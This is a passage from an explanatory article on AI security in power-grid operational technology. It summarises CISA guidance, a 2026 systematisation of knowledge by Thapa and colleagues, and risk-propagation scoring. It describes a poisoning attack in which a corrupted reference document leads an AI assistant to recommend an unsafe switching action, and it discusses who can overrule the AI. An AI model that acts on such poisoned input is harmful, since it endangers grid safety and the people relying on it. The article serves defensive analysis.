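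CISA also recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. This protects the route out, but the forecast still has to come back in. The operator can restrict the return conduit to 24 numbers a day and require a valid signature. To check the numbers, the operator could make a simple forecast from last week's demand and its own thermometer readings, and have an engineer investigate any large difference between the two forecasts.

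### What the agencies recommend

CISA and its partners organise their voluntary guidance around four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Under the second, operators should consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI.

Several recommendations would change the grid operator's threat model. The analysts should add techniques from ATLAS to those from ATT&CK and cover poisoning and misleading inputs. Suppliers should disclose any AI built into their equipment, warn customers if they discover that it can give improper advice, and let operators switch it off. Operators should set thresholds at which the system returns to ordinary automation or manual control. CISA's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions"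 in operational technology.

The guidance also warns that engineers who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. In the tree, the engineers fail to cover a shortage with probability 0.1. If lack of practice raised this to 0.4, the chance of a power cut would rise from 0.0025 to 0.01, even with the same attackers and model. Regular drills without the forecast would therefore be a security control as well as a safety measure.

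Frequent false alarms can also weaken the fallback. CISA asks operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 10,000 readings a day, one of which is faulty, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Engineers would receive about 100 false alarms for each real fault, and might soon stop investigating the alarms.

The guidance doesn't specify where the operator should set its thresholds. CISA also acknowledges that international AI standards mostly concern office systems, and that it is an open question whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for operational technology.

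### How failures spread

The tree covers one operator, but a failure can spread to others through shared suppliers, data and power lines. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews how general-purpose AI, such as language models and agents, changes this risk. It organises 226 sources under five dimensions, with some sources counted under more than one.

| Dimension | Main question | Sources |
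|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What can attackers and defenders do with AI that they couldn't do before? | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | How can a compromised dataset, model or supplier get into the system? | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | How does a failure spread to other systems? | 23 |
| Control authority | Who can actually overrule the AI during an incident? | 40 |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect, contain and recover from a failure? | 35 |

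In the paper's main example, an AI assistant helps engineers at a grid operator diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An engineer under time pressure accepts the recommendation, and other tools reuse the false information. An analyst using STRIDE could find the tampering. The paper's five dimensions add questions about who could stop the action and where the error would spread, some of which are also part of system-theoretic analysis.

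The evidence is thinnest on how failures spread, with only 23 sources. Thapa and colleagues describe a chain in which a poisoned forecast leads to wrong generation schedules, then to relays disconnecting equipment, and then to failures in several systems, but they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of such cascades. Their counts reflect what people have written about, not how often incidents happen. The review concerns general-purpose AI, so its conclusions apply more directly to the assistant than to the forecasting model.

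Thapa and colleagues also find a gap between research and practice. Researchers often test defences offline, on models they can inspect. Infrastructure operators have to keep their systems running, get few opportunities to test, and may depend on models that only the supplier can examine. Thapa and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how long a problem lasts before it is contained, rather than just how accurately software detects it. Suppose a detector notices a false forecast in 1 minute, an engineer takes 14 minutes to confirm it, and a reserve station takes 30 minutes to start. Halving the detector's time would save 30 seconds out of 45 minutes, while keeping the station ready to start in 10 minutes would save 20 minutes.

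Kavallieratos, Spathoulas and Katsikas (2021), in *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*, quantify how risk spreads between the navigation systems of autonomous and remotely controlled ships. They first score the STRIDE threats to each system with DREAD. They then map the flows of information and commands between systems, and give each flow a coefficient from 0 to 1 for how much of the damage passes along it. A search program uses the combined risk to choose controls that reduce both the remaining risk and the cost.

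One way they suggest to set a coefficient is to divide 1 by the number of flows arriving at the receiving system. If the grid operator's forecasting model had four sources of information, each would get a coefficient of 0.25. An analyst can calculate this from a diagram alone, but the method treats every source as equally important. The Swiss experiment suggests that temperature can matter far more than an equal share implies. The grid operator could get better coefficients by changing one source at a time in a copy of its system and measuring how much the generation schedule changes.
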